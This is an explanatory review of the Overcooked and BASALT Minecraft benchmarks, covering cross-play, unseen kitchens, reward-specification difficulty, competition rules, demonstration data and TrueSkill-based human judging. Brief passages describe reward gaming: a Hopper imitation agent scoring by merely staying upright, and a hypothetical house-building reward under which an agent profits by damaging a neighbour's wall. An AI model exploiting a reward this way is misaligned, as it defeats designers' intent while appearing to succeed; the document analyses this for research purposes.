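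None of the reinforcement learning agents scored above 65 percent. Knott and colleagues tried to improve them by starting some training games from states recorded in human games, much as Gessler and colleagues later did with states from cross-play. This raised scores on almost all groups of tests, but average reward stayed the same for agents trained with behaviour-cloned partners and fell for those trained with planners.

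Mixing behaviour-cloned models and planners as training partners had the opposite effect. Average reward was higher than with behaviour-cloned partners alone, but test scores were about the same. The researchers measured reward with the same kind of mixture, which probably favoured these agents, and the whole gain came from one layout.

Knott and colleagues excluded from their unit tests any situation in which the right action was debatable. If the partner is empty-handed, for instance, fetching a dish and fetching an onion may both be reasonable. Players need a convention in such situations, so an agent could pass every test and still clash with its partner. Knott and colleagues also tested only for failures they had thought of, and they did not check whether the test scores predict how well agents work with people.

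### Unfamiliar kitchens

All the agents in these experiments trained and played in the same kitchen. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with unfamiliar partners in kitchens they have not seen. The agents are trained through unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm chooses the training kitchens. Jha and colleagues, who developed a competing approach, report that the agents did poorly on this test and object that the challenge's generator can produce kitchens where soup cannot be made.

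Jha and colleagues' own generator takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, places the pots, onions, dishes and serving areas at random, and ensures that the players can reach what they need. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains an agent by self-play in these kitchens, with the original five layouts left out of training. They compared it with ordinary self-play, FCP and Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), a form of self-play that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and learns to predict the partner's actions. Each of these three methods trained on a single layout, and all four methods trained for 3 billion timesteps.

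FCP and E3T scored 0 in each of 100 newly generated kitchens. Jha and colleagues think these agents had learned sequences of moves, such as going to the third cell from the left and interacting, rather than how to cook. The zeros are weak evidence about cooperation, since an agent that can't find the pot will fail with any partner. But they show that an agent can score high on one layout with only a narrow skill.

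More surprisingly, CEC also had a higher average cross-play score than any rival on the original layouts, although it had never seen them and the rivals had trained on them. Extra training on one layout improved CEC's score there but made it worse in unfamiliar kitchens. These results fit the state-coverage explanation, because an agent that had only played with itself became better with unfamiliar partners after training in more situations.

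A later comparison by Kang and colleagues, using agents they trained themselves, is less favourable to CEC. In cross-play, CEC scored 52 on Counter Circuit, compared with 107 for FCP, and 81 on Forced Coordination, compared with 140. It was 9 points ahead on Coordination Ring. CEC had 100 times as much training as FCP, so a lack of training does not explain its lower scores. Varied kitchens may therefore be a less reliable substitute for varied partners than the first study suggested. Zhang and colleagues vary both, and have also tried this in a second game where two players must reach the same goal and stay there.

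### From strangers to people

The state-coverage experiment compared agents from different training runs and included no human participants. Gessler and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the original game was a challenging benchmark for working with partners of varied skill and strategy, and they leave testing OvercookedV2 with people to future work. Their conclusion that Overcooked is unsuitable therefore applies only to zero-shot coordination in the strict sense.

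The audit does not change the human studies' finding that people deliver more soups with some agents than with others. But it makes it more plausible that some agents do better because they encountered more situations in training. Carroll and colleagues had thought it unlikely that their human-aware agent did better only because its erratic training partner led it into more situations. FCP's early copies also lead an agent into situations that skilled partners would avoid. Both methods may owe part of their success with people to this wider experience rather than to any understanding of human habits.

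The evidence for this is mixed. Knott and colleagues found that starting from recorded human states did not raise the average reward, although their agents already trained with human models and may have had less to gain. None of these studies ran the obvious test, which is to have people play with both a human-aware agent and a self-play agent trained on added states.

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, and drew the agent for each round from a different training run. People scored significantly higher with CEC, which had trained with a single partner across many kitchens, than with FCP (p < .001), even though FCP had trained with many partners and only in the test kitchen.

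But people scored highest with E3T, which had done worse than CEC in cross-play. The comparison is not exact, because the cross-play average covers five layouts and the human study only two. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, E3T also had lower cross-play scores than FCP and CEC on both layouts that people played. A method can apparently do badly when paired with agents trained separately by the same procedure and still do well with people, perhaps because people adapt to it.

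Participants' ratings put the agents in yet another order. They rated CEC as more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and it collided with them least often. They also rated the version with extra training on the test layout significantly better than E3T (p < .01). Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent loses points when it gives way to a person with a poor strategy.

### What researchers have used since

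No one seems to have published a reply to Gessler and colleagues, and many researchers still use the original game. Kang and colleagues, for example, do not cite the audit. *CooT* (2025) had people make onion soup with seven agents in each of three layouts. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) uses Overcooked-AI because its experiments required a game in which the best policy depends on the partner's hidden characteristics. That choice does not contradict the audit, because a partner can be slow or unskilled without following a different convention.

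Other researchers have changed the kitchens. *ZSC-Eval* had already added new layouts and recipes. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trains agents on 6,000 generated layouts and tests them with a human proxy on five unseen ones. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) simplifies the game to a 5 × 5 grid where players only carry onions to a pot. It compares 60 agents in cross-play, but the task leaves little room for the division of labour that made Overcooked interesting.

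*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adopted OvercookedV2, but only the simple Demo Cook layout. Added states helped most on that layout, raising the cross-play score of self-play agents from 36 to 112 without any new coordination method. A gain there would be evidence of better coordination only if a new method beat 112 under the same conditions.

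## The BASALT Minecraft tasks and their rules

Unlike Overcooked, BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) has no score, because its designers chose tasks that they thought nobody could write a score for. It started as a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021 and ran again in 2022. The organisers then turned it into a benchmark that researchers can use at any time.

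### Games that give the goal away

Many Atari games are a poor test of learning from people because an agent can work out the goal without ever seeing the score. Rohin Shah, BASALT's lead organiser, gives the example of Pong in his newsletter. The agent either hits the ball back or loses, so it has few other goals to pursue.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward, has the same weakness. In the experiment that Shah and colleagues cite in their proposal, Kostrikov and colleagues (2018) used generative adversarial imitation learning. This method trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that looks like the expert's. In a common version the reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour is the expert's. If D is always 1/2, the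 reward contains nothing from the demonstrations, and the agent gets log 2, or about 0.69, at every timestep whatever it does. But an attempt ends when the robot falls, so the agent collects more reward the longer it stays upright, and it learns to do that. Hopper's real score includes one point for each timestep upright, and an attempt lasts at most 1,000 timesteps, so standing still is enough to explain the agent's score of about 1,000.

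Survival is a much poorer guide to the goal in Minecraft. An agent that only tries to stay alive can stand in a field for a whole attempt without finding a cave or building a house. Curiosity might help a little more, since an agent that looks for new places may well wander into a cave. But the cave task also requires the agent to end the attempt while inside, and a merely curious agent would keep going.

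According to Shah, the lack of a true score also makes it harder to overestimate a method. On an ordinary benchmark, researchers can try many training settings and keep the ones that earn the most reward, which they couldn't do for a real task without a score. They also often take their demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward instead of from people. Human demonstrations differ from artificial ones because people, for example, stop to think. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, whose work Shah summarises in the same newsletter, found that the best loss function also differs between the two. BASALT has no reward on which to train an artificial demonstrator.

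If nobody can write a reward function for a task, nobody can write a program to score it correctly either, because a researcher could use the program's score at the end of each attempt as the reward. Organisers could avoid this problem by scoring attempts with data from inside the simulator that entrants may not use. Shah writes that the team considered such tasks but didn't like them as much. Automatic judges that learn from human judgements are also possible, since nobody writes their scoring rule by hand.

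### The four tasks

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the task descriptions that entrants received in 2022. The starting items below come from the documentation for MineRL, the software that connects agents to Minecraft. The game runs at 20 timesteps per second.

| Task | Starting place | Starting items | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
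| FindCave | Plains | None | 3 minutes (3,600 timesteps) |
| MakeWaterfall | Mountains | A bucket of water, 20 cobblestones, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel | 5 minutes (6,000 timesteps) |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | In or near a village | 64 fences, 64 gates, a carrot, wheat and wheat seeds | 5 minutes (6,000 timesteps) |
| BuildVillageHouse | In or near a village | 64 each of 28 materials, a stone axe and a stone pickaxe | 12 minutes (14,400 timesteps) |

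In FindCave, the agent must look for a cave and, once inside, press Escape to end the attempt. It may not dig down from the surface to find one. The organisers meant this to be the easiest task, but a scoring program would still need a rule for when a hollow in a hillside is deep enough to count as a cave.

In MakeWaterfall, the agent must build a "beautiful" waterfall and then take a "scenic picture" of it. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's final view counts as the picture. In 2021, the agent took the picture by throwing a snowball. A program with access to the game's data could check whether the agent had poured water down a slope, but not whether the view was scenic.

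CreateVillageAnimalPen has the most conditions that a program could check by counting. The pen must be next to a house, have at least one gate and contain at least two animals of one kind and none of any other. The agent can lure animals with food, and may kill any of the wrong kind that get in. It must not harm the village, for instance by taking animals from existing pens. Even the conditions that can be checked by counting can be unclear. The competition's description lists rabbits among the animals allowed, but MineRL's documentation leaves them out, so a pen with two rabbits satisfies only the competition's version of the task.

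In BuildVillageHouse, the agent must build a new house in the village's style and in an appropriate place, such as beside the path, without harming the village. It must then give a brief tour by turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof are visible. Village types vary with the terrain, so the agent carries materials ranging from sandstone and cactus to packed ice. The organisers meant this to be the hardest task.

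### Trying to write a reward for the house

If a designer scored "in the style of the village" as the share of the new building's blocks that are of a type found in the village's houses, a solid heap of oak and cobblestone would get full marks in a village built of those materials. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) shows the form that judges fill in for this task, which has separate questions about which player used the right types of block, whose structure looked most like a house and whose house better matched the village's style.

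The designer could add rules that require walls, a roof, a door and an enclosed room. These rules would exclude the heap, but a plain box made of the right materials would still get full marks. A stricter formula would compare the new house with the existing ones block by block. An exact copy would then score highest, but the organisers told players they were more interested in slight deviations from the existing houses.

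So the designer might reward a 90 percent match instead, which permits 20 changes to a house of 200 blocks. If one agent replaces 20 wall blocks with windows and another leaves 20 holes in the roof, both houses match exactly 90 percent. To score the windows higher, the designer needs a rule for which changes preserve the style, and that is the rule the designer was already trying to write.

"Without harming the village" is no easier to specify. A penalty for every block that changes in the village would punish an agent for levelling the ground, which the organisers say may be necessary. If the penalty covers only houses and farms, the agent can attack villagers without being penalised. The designer can add villagers and penned animals to the list, but the organisers give these only as examples of harm. The list would still miss other kinds, such as building a house across a neighbour's front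 door.

A more general formula would compare the village after the attempt with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing. This would catch harms nobody thought to list, but it would also count the new house as a change. Villagers and animals also move about by themselves, so the village could differ between two attempts even if the agent did nothing in either.

The designer also has to weigh style against harm, for example with the reward S − λH, where S is the mark for the house, H is the number of harmful changes and λ is the penalty for each. Suppose a finished house earns 100 points and half a house earns 50. With λ = 1, an agent that takes 40 blocks from a neighbour's wall and finishes in time gets 60 points, while a careful agent that runs out of time halfway gets 50. With a very large λ, an unskilled agent does best by standing still. Milani and colleagues recognise a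 similar problem in the judges' answers, where they expect an agent that acts at random to score poorly on everything except causing the least harm.

The designers claim only that writing rewards or scripts for these tasks would take longer than building a system that learns from demonstrations. A good reward formula may still be possible, and a patient programmer could keep fixing its gaps.

### What entrants may do

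The organisers let entrants test that claim by allowing almost any method, including hand-written rewards and scripts, which a benchmark based on Atari would have to ban. In the comments on *BASALT*, a LessWrong post, one of the designers argued that if rewards really are hard to specify, there should be tasks where people fail to specify them even when they are free to try. A commenter objected that MakeWaterfall was simple enough to solve without any machine learning, given a massive amount of work, so methods that succeed here might not scale to harder tasks. The designer was more worried about scripts than about rewards, and the team had already dropped a couple of candidate tasks because they looked too easy to solve by hand. The worry was reasonable, since the first-placed teams in both years scripted parts of the tasks.

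The most important rule bars entrants from taking extra data from the Minecraft simulator, because a robot in the real world would have no such data. For example, they may not query the simulator to check whether the agent is in a village and use the result as a reward in training, even if the finished agent works from images alone. AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, also rules out using the distance to the nearest tree or a list of the blocks around the agent. Nor may entrants have the game engine generate labelled pictures of trees and train a network to recognise them. Anyone who writes a reward function therefore has to compute it almost entirely from what is on the screen.

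Entrants submit a trained agent for each task, along with the code that trained it. The organisers inspect the finalists' code and rerun it with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks. Teams can divide both allowances among the tasks as they like. The early draft of the rules had suggested about five hours of feedback per task, or twice as much in total. If the code needs human feedback while it runs, contractors with at most 30 minutes of training provide it through an English-language interface.

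These limits keep retraining affordable and stop the team with the largest network and the most feedback from winning automatically. In 2022, the organisers retrained the finalists on a single NVIDIA Tesla K80, a GPU that was eight years old. Entrants could upload at most 30 MB of data and public models, not counting resources the organisers supplied.

The organizers retrain agents only to catch cheating, and they rank teams by the agents they submitted. In 2021, Shah and colleagues found that the retrained agents behaved much like the originals and disqualified nobody. Some cheating would be hard to spot, though. For example, a team could use simulator data to find good training settings and then submit code that contains only the settings. Outside the competition, nobody retrains the agents, so the benchmark relies on researchers to follow the rules and report honestly.

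### Mouse and keyboard control, and a task with a reward

In the 2021 competition, an agent could craft an item with a single command. In 2022, the organisers switched to a version of the simulator with the same controls people use. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* explains that the agent has to open its inventory and craft with the mouse. This makes the house task considerably harder, because the agent starts with logs but no planks or doors. To make a wooden door, it must turn logs into planks, make a crafting table from some of the planks, place the table and arrange six more planks on it.

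To help with the harder controls, the organisers let entrants start from VPT, a model OpenAI trained on video to play Minecraft. They also offered $100,000 for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks. An agent would reach human level on a task if judges preferred its recordings to human ones at least half the time. No agent reached human level in either competition.

The organisers added a fifth task, ObtainDiamondShovel, which does have a reward. The agent starts in a new world and earns points the first time it reaches each stage on the way to a diamond shovel, with 2,048 points for the shovel itself. The competition used this task as an introductory track where newcomers could learn to use the software. An agent's score was its best result in 20 attempts, which is a poor measure of reliability. For example, one of the VPT models finds diamonds in 20 percent of attempts.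 If the attempts are independent, its chance of finding diamonds at least once in 20 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent.

A task with a reward is also useful for testing code that learns from people, because a program can stand in for the person. Shah and colleagues had suggested this in 2021 for TreeChop, a simpler MineRL task with a reward. If two recordings τ₁ and τ₂ earn rewards R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), the simulated person prefers τ₁ with probability

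P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp(βR(τ₁)) / [exp(βR(τ₁)) + exp(βR(τ₂))]

β sets how consistent the choices are. With β = 0, the simulated person chooses at random. With β = 0.5 and rewards of 10 and 8, they choose the better recording 73 percent of the time. Simulated choices let a researcher find faults in the code before paying anyone for feedback, but a method that works with them may still fail with real people's less regular choices.

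### How BASALT differs from MineRL Diamond

ObtainDiamondShovel extends the task from MineRL Diamond, an older Minecraft competition in which the agent has to obtain a diamond. MineRL Diamond and BASALT both supply human demonstrations. In MineRL Diamond, the reward defines the goal and demonstrations help the agent reach it with less practice, whereas in BASALT demonstrations and other feedback have to replace the reward.

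MineRL Diamond limits how much an agent can practise in the game, restricts methods that build in human knowledge of Minecraft and allows only a fixed set of demonstrations. In BASALT, the agent lacks human knowledge of the task, so entrants can supply it in any form and collect more feedback of their own.

The diamond task also shaped the rules of the permanent benchmark. Many researchers had claimed to solve that task, but often after giving the agent the full game state, simplifying its actions or changing how the game worked. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues therefore ask researchers to leave the environments unmodified, show agents only the images and have human judges assess them in a fixed list of worlds. Researchers may simplify the actions if they do so for every method they compare. The list of test worlds is public, so the testing rule too depends on researchers not tuning their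 agents to those worlds.

### The recorded demonstrations

In 2021, entrants received only 40 to 80 demonstrations per task. The far larger collection released for 2022, which forms half of the BEDD dataset, contains 26 million frames. Each frame is a 640 × 360 image paired with the player's keyboard and mouse actions.

| Task | Videos | Attempts | Hours | Average attempt | Ended by the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
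| FindCave | 5,466 | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 4,176 | 97 | 84 seconds | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 2,708 | 89 | 119 seconds | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 778 | 85 | 391 seconds | 92% |
| Total | 13,928 | 13,128 | 361 | 99 seconds | 95% |

The competition retrospective by Milani and colleagues gives the total as over 600 hours. 361 hours is more likely to be right, because 26 million frames at 20 frames per second last about 361 hours.

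The organisers hired 20 contractors through the freelance website Upwork and paid them $20 an hour. All had already recorded Minecraft play for other datasets. They received nearly the same task descriptions as the entrants, along with example videos, and made the recordings between April and July 2022. Three members of the BASALT team added recordings of their own.

Milani and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the player ended it, rather than dying or running out of time. Nobody checked every recording to see whether the player had done the task. One FindCave attempt counts as a success although the player quit in under two seconds, probably by accident. In another recording, the player made stone tools instead of looking for a cave.

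In 67 attempts, one contractor found a cave but kept exploring, then left to look for other caves. These are only about 1.2 percent of the FindCave attempts, but an agent trained on them learns to keep walking when it should stop. Some MakeWaterfall players made the opposite mistake and stared at the finished waterfall until time ran out.

Other faults come from the recording software. It cut videos into five-minute pieces, so one attempt at building a house can span three files, and it didn't reliably mark which pieces belonged together. Milani and colleagues reassembled the attempts with a rule that is wrong less than 1 percent of the time, and published the resulting lists. A few attempts are missing their first five minutes, and in one the video runs for over three minutes but the recorded actions cover only 20 seconds. The video compression also varies between recordings in ways that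 people can't see but a neural network might detect.

Behaviour cloning would have a problem even with perfect recordings, because the most important actions are rare. An average MakeWaterfall attempt has about 1,680 frames. If the player pours the water in one of them, a policy that never pours can still predict the player's action in 99.9 percent of frames. The organisers saw this problem in their own behaviour-cloning agent in 2021, which learned to walk up to waterfalls but did not usually make one. The agent also had no memory, so it could not distinguish a waterfall it had made from any other.

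## How human judges rank BASALT agents

BASALT's judges compare recordings of two attempts, and a rating system turns thousands of their answers into a score for each agent. Milani and colleagues prefer comparisons to marks because agents often complete only part of a task, and it is hard to mark a half-built house, for example, consistently on its own.

### One judgement from start to finish

In 2022, the judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When a worker accepted a job, the competition's website picked one of the four tasks at random and showed recordings of two agents attempting it. Both recordings came from the same seed, so the agents had started in the same place with the same surroundings, and neither had an unfair advantage such as starting closer to a cave.

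Suppose the task is MakeWaterfall. The judge reads the description of the task and can watch example videos, with notes on what makes them good. The two recordings carry only the labels "Left Player" and "Right Player". The judge then fills in this form:

| Part | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Which players made a waterfall? Which of them had their own waterfall in view when the recording stopped? | A tick for each player it applies to |
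| Comparative | Which player moved more efficiently, chose a better location, took a better picture and seemed more human-like? | Left, right, draw or not applicable |
| Verdict | Which player is better overall? | Left, right or draw |
| Reason | Why? | At least 100 characters |

In a hypothetical comparison, the left player pours water down a slope but ends the attempt facing the sky, while the right player pours nothing, walks smoothly to a natural waterfall and ends with a good view of it. The judge ticks the first factual question for the left player and leaves the second blank for both. The right player moved more efficiently. The answer about the picture has to be "draw", because neither player photographed a waterfall they had made. The judge decides the overall winner, since the form has no rule for weighing a real waterfall against better movement.

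The instructions on the 2022 form still described throwing a snowball to take the picture, although players now pressed Escape instead. A judge who waited for a snowball might have concluded that nobody had taken a picture.

The forms for the other tasks have the same structure but different questions. The CreateVillageAnimalPen form has six factual questions, such as whether the pen has a gate, and four comparative ones. The BuildVillageHouse form has one factual question, about harm to the village, and seven comparative ones about matters such as location, materials and style. None of its questions covers the tour of the house that the task requires, so a judge who relied on them could overlook it.

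### How TrueSkill updates a rating

The evaluation half of BEDD contains 3,049 completed forms from 2022, which compare 17 agents, including two human experts. There are 136 possible pairs of agents, so each pair has fewer than six comparisons per task on average, too few to rank the agents from direct comparisons alone. A rating system can also use indirect evidence. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is probably better than C.

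BASALT uses TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed to match players in online games. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel model each player's skill as a normal distribution whose mean μ is the estimated skill and whose standard deviation σ is the uncertainty in that estimate. A player's performance in one game varies around their skill with standard deviation β. A player wins if their performance exceeds the opponent's by more than a margin ε, and a smaller difference is a draw.

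For agents 1 and 2, let

c² = 2β² + σ₁² + σ₂², t = (μ₁ − μ₂)/c, e = ε/c

and let φ and Φ be the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If agent 1 wins, the two correction terms are

v = φ(t − e) / Φ(t − e)

w = v(v + t − e)

If the judge calls a draw, they are

v = [φ(e + t) − φ(e − t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

w = v² + [(e − t)φ(e − t) + (e + t)φ(e + t)] / [Φ(e − t) − Φ(−e − t)]

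In both cases, the new ratings are

μ₁ ← μ₁ + vσ₁²/c, μ₂ ← μ₂ − vσ₂²/c

σᵢ² ← σᵢ²(1 − wσᵢ²/c²) for each agent i

Under the default settings of the Python package TrueSkill, two new agents each start with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, β is 4.17, and the draw probability is 10 percent, which makes ε about 0.74. These values give c = 13.18, t = 0 and e = 0.056. If agent 1 wins, v is 0.834 and w is 0.649. The winner's rating μ rises by 0.834 × 69.44/13.18, or 4.40, to 29.40, and the loser's falls to 20.60. The uncertainty σ falls to 7.17 for both agents.

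After a draw, v is 0 and w is 0.999, so both ratings stay at 25 and the uncertainties fall to 6.46. The draw reduces the uncertainty more than the win does because it shows that the two performances were very close, while a win shows only that one agent was better by some amount. Milani and colleagues call draws uninformative in their retrospective on the 2022 competition, but this is true only in the sense that a draw does not rank one agent above the other.

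A draw is less informative when draws are common. With a draw probability of 80 percent, the margin is ten times as wide. A draw between two new agents then lowers the uncertainty less, to 6.68, and a win moves each rating by 6.30 points instead of 4.40. The package's documentation advises users to set the draw probability to the rate they observe.

An unexpected result changes the ratings more than an expected one. If the first winner in the example beats the same opponent again, each rating moves by 1.8 points. If the opponent wins instead, each moves by 6.0, which leaves the opponent ahead by 26.6 to 23.4 although each agent has won once. The order of the results can matter because TrueSkill saves computation by keeping a separate normal distribution for each player after every game and discarding the information that links their ratings. The effect shrinks as answers accumulate, but it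 is another reason not to trust a small lead.

### Choosing the next pair

The organisers used the current ratings to choose pairs whose comparison would reduce the uncertainty most. Herbrich and colleagues argue that evenly matched games serve this purpose, because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. Their measure of match quality is

q = √(2β²/c²) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2c²))

However, q also falls when σ₁ or σ₂ is large, so always choosing the pair with the highest q would favour agents that the judges have already seen many times. The table compares three pairs, using invented ratings and the default settings. The last column is the expected drop in σ₁² + σ₂² from one judgement.

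| Pair | Match quality | Expected drop in variance |
|---|---|---|
| New agent (μ = 25, σ = 8.33) and known agent (μ = 25, σ = 1.5) | 0.57 | 30 |
| New agent (μ = 25, σ = 8.33) and known agent (μ = 10, σ = 1.5) | 0.20 | 14 |
| Two known agents (μ = 25 and 25.5, σ = 1.5) | 0.94 | 0.2 |

Herbrich and colleagues point out that the new agent needs an opponent near its own level. But the pair with the highest match quality is by far the worst choice for reducing uncertainty, because the judges already know both agents well.

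### Combining the four tasks

Each agent gets a separate TrueSkill rating for each task. Before the first competition, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) set out a plan to combine these ratings by rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each task, then averaging each agent's results across tasks. This would prevent a task from dominating the average just because its ratings were more spread out.

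The plan has a flaw when all the agents do about equally well or badly on a task. Their ratings then differ mostly by chance, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns these chance differences into large ones. The organisers therefore changed the formula to

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is an agent's rating, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on the task. (They are not the μ and σ that TrueSkill keeps for each agent.)

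Suppose four agents have the following ratings. Their ratings for finding caves differ clearly, with a standard deviation of 2.92. None of them can build a house, so their ratings for that task have a standard deviation of only 0.22.

| Agent | Cave rating | House rating | Average without the floor | Average with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 24.7 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| B | 26 | 25.3 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
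| C | 24 | 25.1 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| D | 21 | 24.9 | −0.91 | −0.74 |

Without the floor, B wins easily because it leads A by 0.6 points on a task that both failed. With the floor, A wins because it is better at finding caves.

The floor also determined who won the 2021 competition. Shah and colleagues' normalised house scores all lie between −0.12 and 0.18. If you rescale each task's published scores to a standard deviation of 1, the winning team, KAIROS, drops to fourth place and the runner-up wins. The organisers had a good reason for the floor, since a single agent's rating was typically uncertain by about 0.7, far more than the differences on the house task. But the floor also gives more weight to tasks on which the agents differ a lot, and KAIROS won because of one very high score, on MakeWaterfall.

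### The judges in 2021 and 2022

In 2021, a small group of hired contractors made all the comparisons for the final ranking. The organisers had allowed two weeks for the evaluation but finished it about a week before the conference workshop. They recommended allowing at least three months in future. The following year, they collected answers from November 2022 to January 2023.

For 2022, the organizers recruited a larger group of judges through Mechanical Turk. Workers needed at least 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate of 99 percent. They then took an eight-question checkbox test on Minecraft, with questions such as what a bed can do and which creatures can hurt the player. To pass, a worker had to get 65 percent of the boxes right, including wrong answers correctly left unticked. If the test had, hypothetically, 30 boxes, someone ticking at random would pass about 5 percent of the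 time. The test could keep out most people who knew nothing about the game, but it did not check whether workers could judge a building.

The organisers received 3,466 answers and removed 417, or 12 percent, mostly after reading the written reasons and finding duplicates or irrelevant text. They say requiring a reason helped substantially. This requirement would probably work less well today, because a worker could have a language model write a plausible reason without watching the videos.

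The remaining 3,049 answers came from 65 people. About ten of them gave over 100 answers each, together at least a third of the total, but no one gave more than 10 percent. The table combines draw counts from the retrospective by Milani and colleagues with average times from BEDD.

| Task | Answers | Draws | Share of draws | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 28% | 5.0 minutes |
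| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% | 4.9 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 914 | 404 | 44% | 5.3 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | 731 | 320 | 44% | 6.3 minutes |

The organisers collected extra answers for the animal pen and the house because so many comparisons ended in draws.

Workers received $3.75 per answer, a rate meant to pay $15 an hour if each answer took 15 minutes. Answers took 5.12 minutes on average, so workers earned about $44 an hour. This was generous, but a fixed payment per answer also rewards speed. An attempt at the house task can last 12 minutes, so two full-length recordings take 24 minutes to watch one after the other at normal speed. A judge who spends six minutes on such a pair must speed up the recordings or skip parts, even when watching both at once, and could miss a brief act of damage to the village.

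The whole evaluation cost $14,849.16, or $4.87 for each answer kept and about $870 for each of the 17 agents. The estimate in the 2021 proposal was $100 per submission.

### Why there were fewer draws

In 2021, judges called a draw in about 80 percent of comparisons. In 2022, they did so in 28 to 44 percent. Milani and colleagues report that the agents performed better in 2022, which might account for the drop, but they add that the change from contractors to crowd workers may explain it. Some people call a draw whenever neither player finishes the task, while others pick the one who got closer, so a group with more of the latter would call fewer draws on the same recordings.

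The 2022 comparisons also included two human experts and an agent that acted at random, whereas the 2021 leaderboard had only the ten teams and the organisers' baseline. An expert is easy to tell apart from a weak agent, so adding experts lowers the number of draws even if the teams' own agents are no better. How the pairs are chosen matters too, because agents with similar ratings tend to draw more often.

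Draws measure how similar two attempts look, regardless of quality. If every agent built a perfect animal pen, nearly every comparison would be a draw. The organisers could show the 2021 recordings to the 2022 judges to separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the agents.

### Objections to ranking by comparison

A TrueSkill rating is meaningful only within the group of agents that the judges compared. A team with a normalised score of 0.6 in 2021 was not necessarily better than a team with 0.1 in 2022, because the opponents and judges were different. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this in their retrospective. Including human experts and a random agent partly solves the problem by showing where a good player and a useless one would rank. The factual questions also help, because the share of recordings in which an agent created a waterfall does not depend on its opponents.

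Teams with similar scores may rank differently if the evaluation is repeated. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues expected a second evaluation to give consistent but not identical numbers. They planned to reduce the noise by first showing judges examples of good and bad attempts and by collecting enough comparisons. After the competition, they conceded that another evaluation might well put the top three teams in a different order. The teams' average scores were 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. If each task rating has an uncertainty of about 0.7 and the errors are independent, the difference between two averages has an uncertainty of about 0.5. With a lead of 0.06, there is then only about a 55 percent chance that the winner was really better than the runner-up.

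Collecting more judgements would not remove all the noise, because the judges keep seeing the same recordings. In 2022, each agent had ten test worlds per task (the list published in BEDD has eleven), and an average recording appeared in eight to eleven comparisons. Suppose an agent finds a cave in half of all attempts. In a sample of ten, it has about a one in three chance of succeeding at most three times or at least seven times. Its rating would then be too low or too high, even with a thousand judges. TrueSkill's uncertainty does not account for this, because it treats repeated views of one recording as independent evidence. Using the same worlds for all agents makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the chance in each agent's own actions.

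The public leaderboard in 2021 was even less reliable. The organisers could not afford to pay judges throughout the competition, so they let anyone compare recordings online. Whenever a team submitted another agent, it had to judge other teams' agents, which the organisers expected to take an hour or two. People who contributed comparisons could also win prizes in a lottery. The leaderboard still received too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's. The unreliable leaderboard made it hard for teams to tell whether a change had improved their agent. Shah and colleagues recommend that future organisers either make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it.

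The objection that judges may reward the wrong features is harder to answer. Shah and colleagues reply in the proposal that this is not a major problem for a competition, because entrants should aim to satisfy the judges, whatever the organisers care about. They add that real applications would need to check that the judges' opinions reflect real value. The reply is convincing as a defence of the contest's fairness, but less so for a benchmark meant to measure whether agents do what a designer intends.

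Milani and colleagues published one randomly chosen reason from the judges for each task. For MakeWaterfall, the judge wrote that the left player could not even climb a mountain, while the right player had not finished the task either but at least "seemed to know how to navigate and move around". This is a sensible way to choose between two failures, but it means an agent can gain rating points by moving around well without ever making a waterfall. Because the 2022 teams could start from VPT, part of an agent's rating may reflect VPT's skill at moving around instead of what the team taught the agent.

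The organisers partly address this problem by asking judges about specific features as well as the overall verdict. A researcher can then check whether an agent with a high rating actually made waterfalls. Shah and colleagues admit that judges may still rely on features that no question covers. The questions may also influence the verdict, since the instructions suggest using them to decide who did better. Because the organisers collected no demographic information, nobody can check whether groups of people differ in what they consider a beautiful waterfall. If half the judges prefer tall waterfalls and half prefer wide ones, TrueSkill gives both kinds a middling rating and treats the disagreement as noise.

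### Adding a new agent to the ranking

BEDD lets researchers rank a new agent without repeating the whole evaluation. They record the agent in the published test worlds and add the videos to Milani and colleagues' evaluation website, which anyone can run. The stored answers supply ratings for the 17 earlier agents, and the new agent starts with the default rating and a large uncertainty. Human judges then compare the new agent's videos with the stored ones, and each answer updates the agent's rating.

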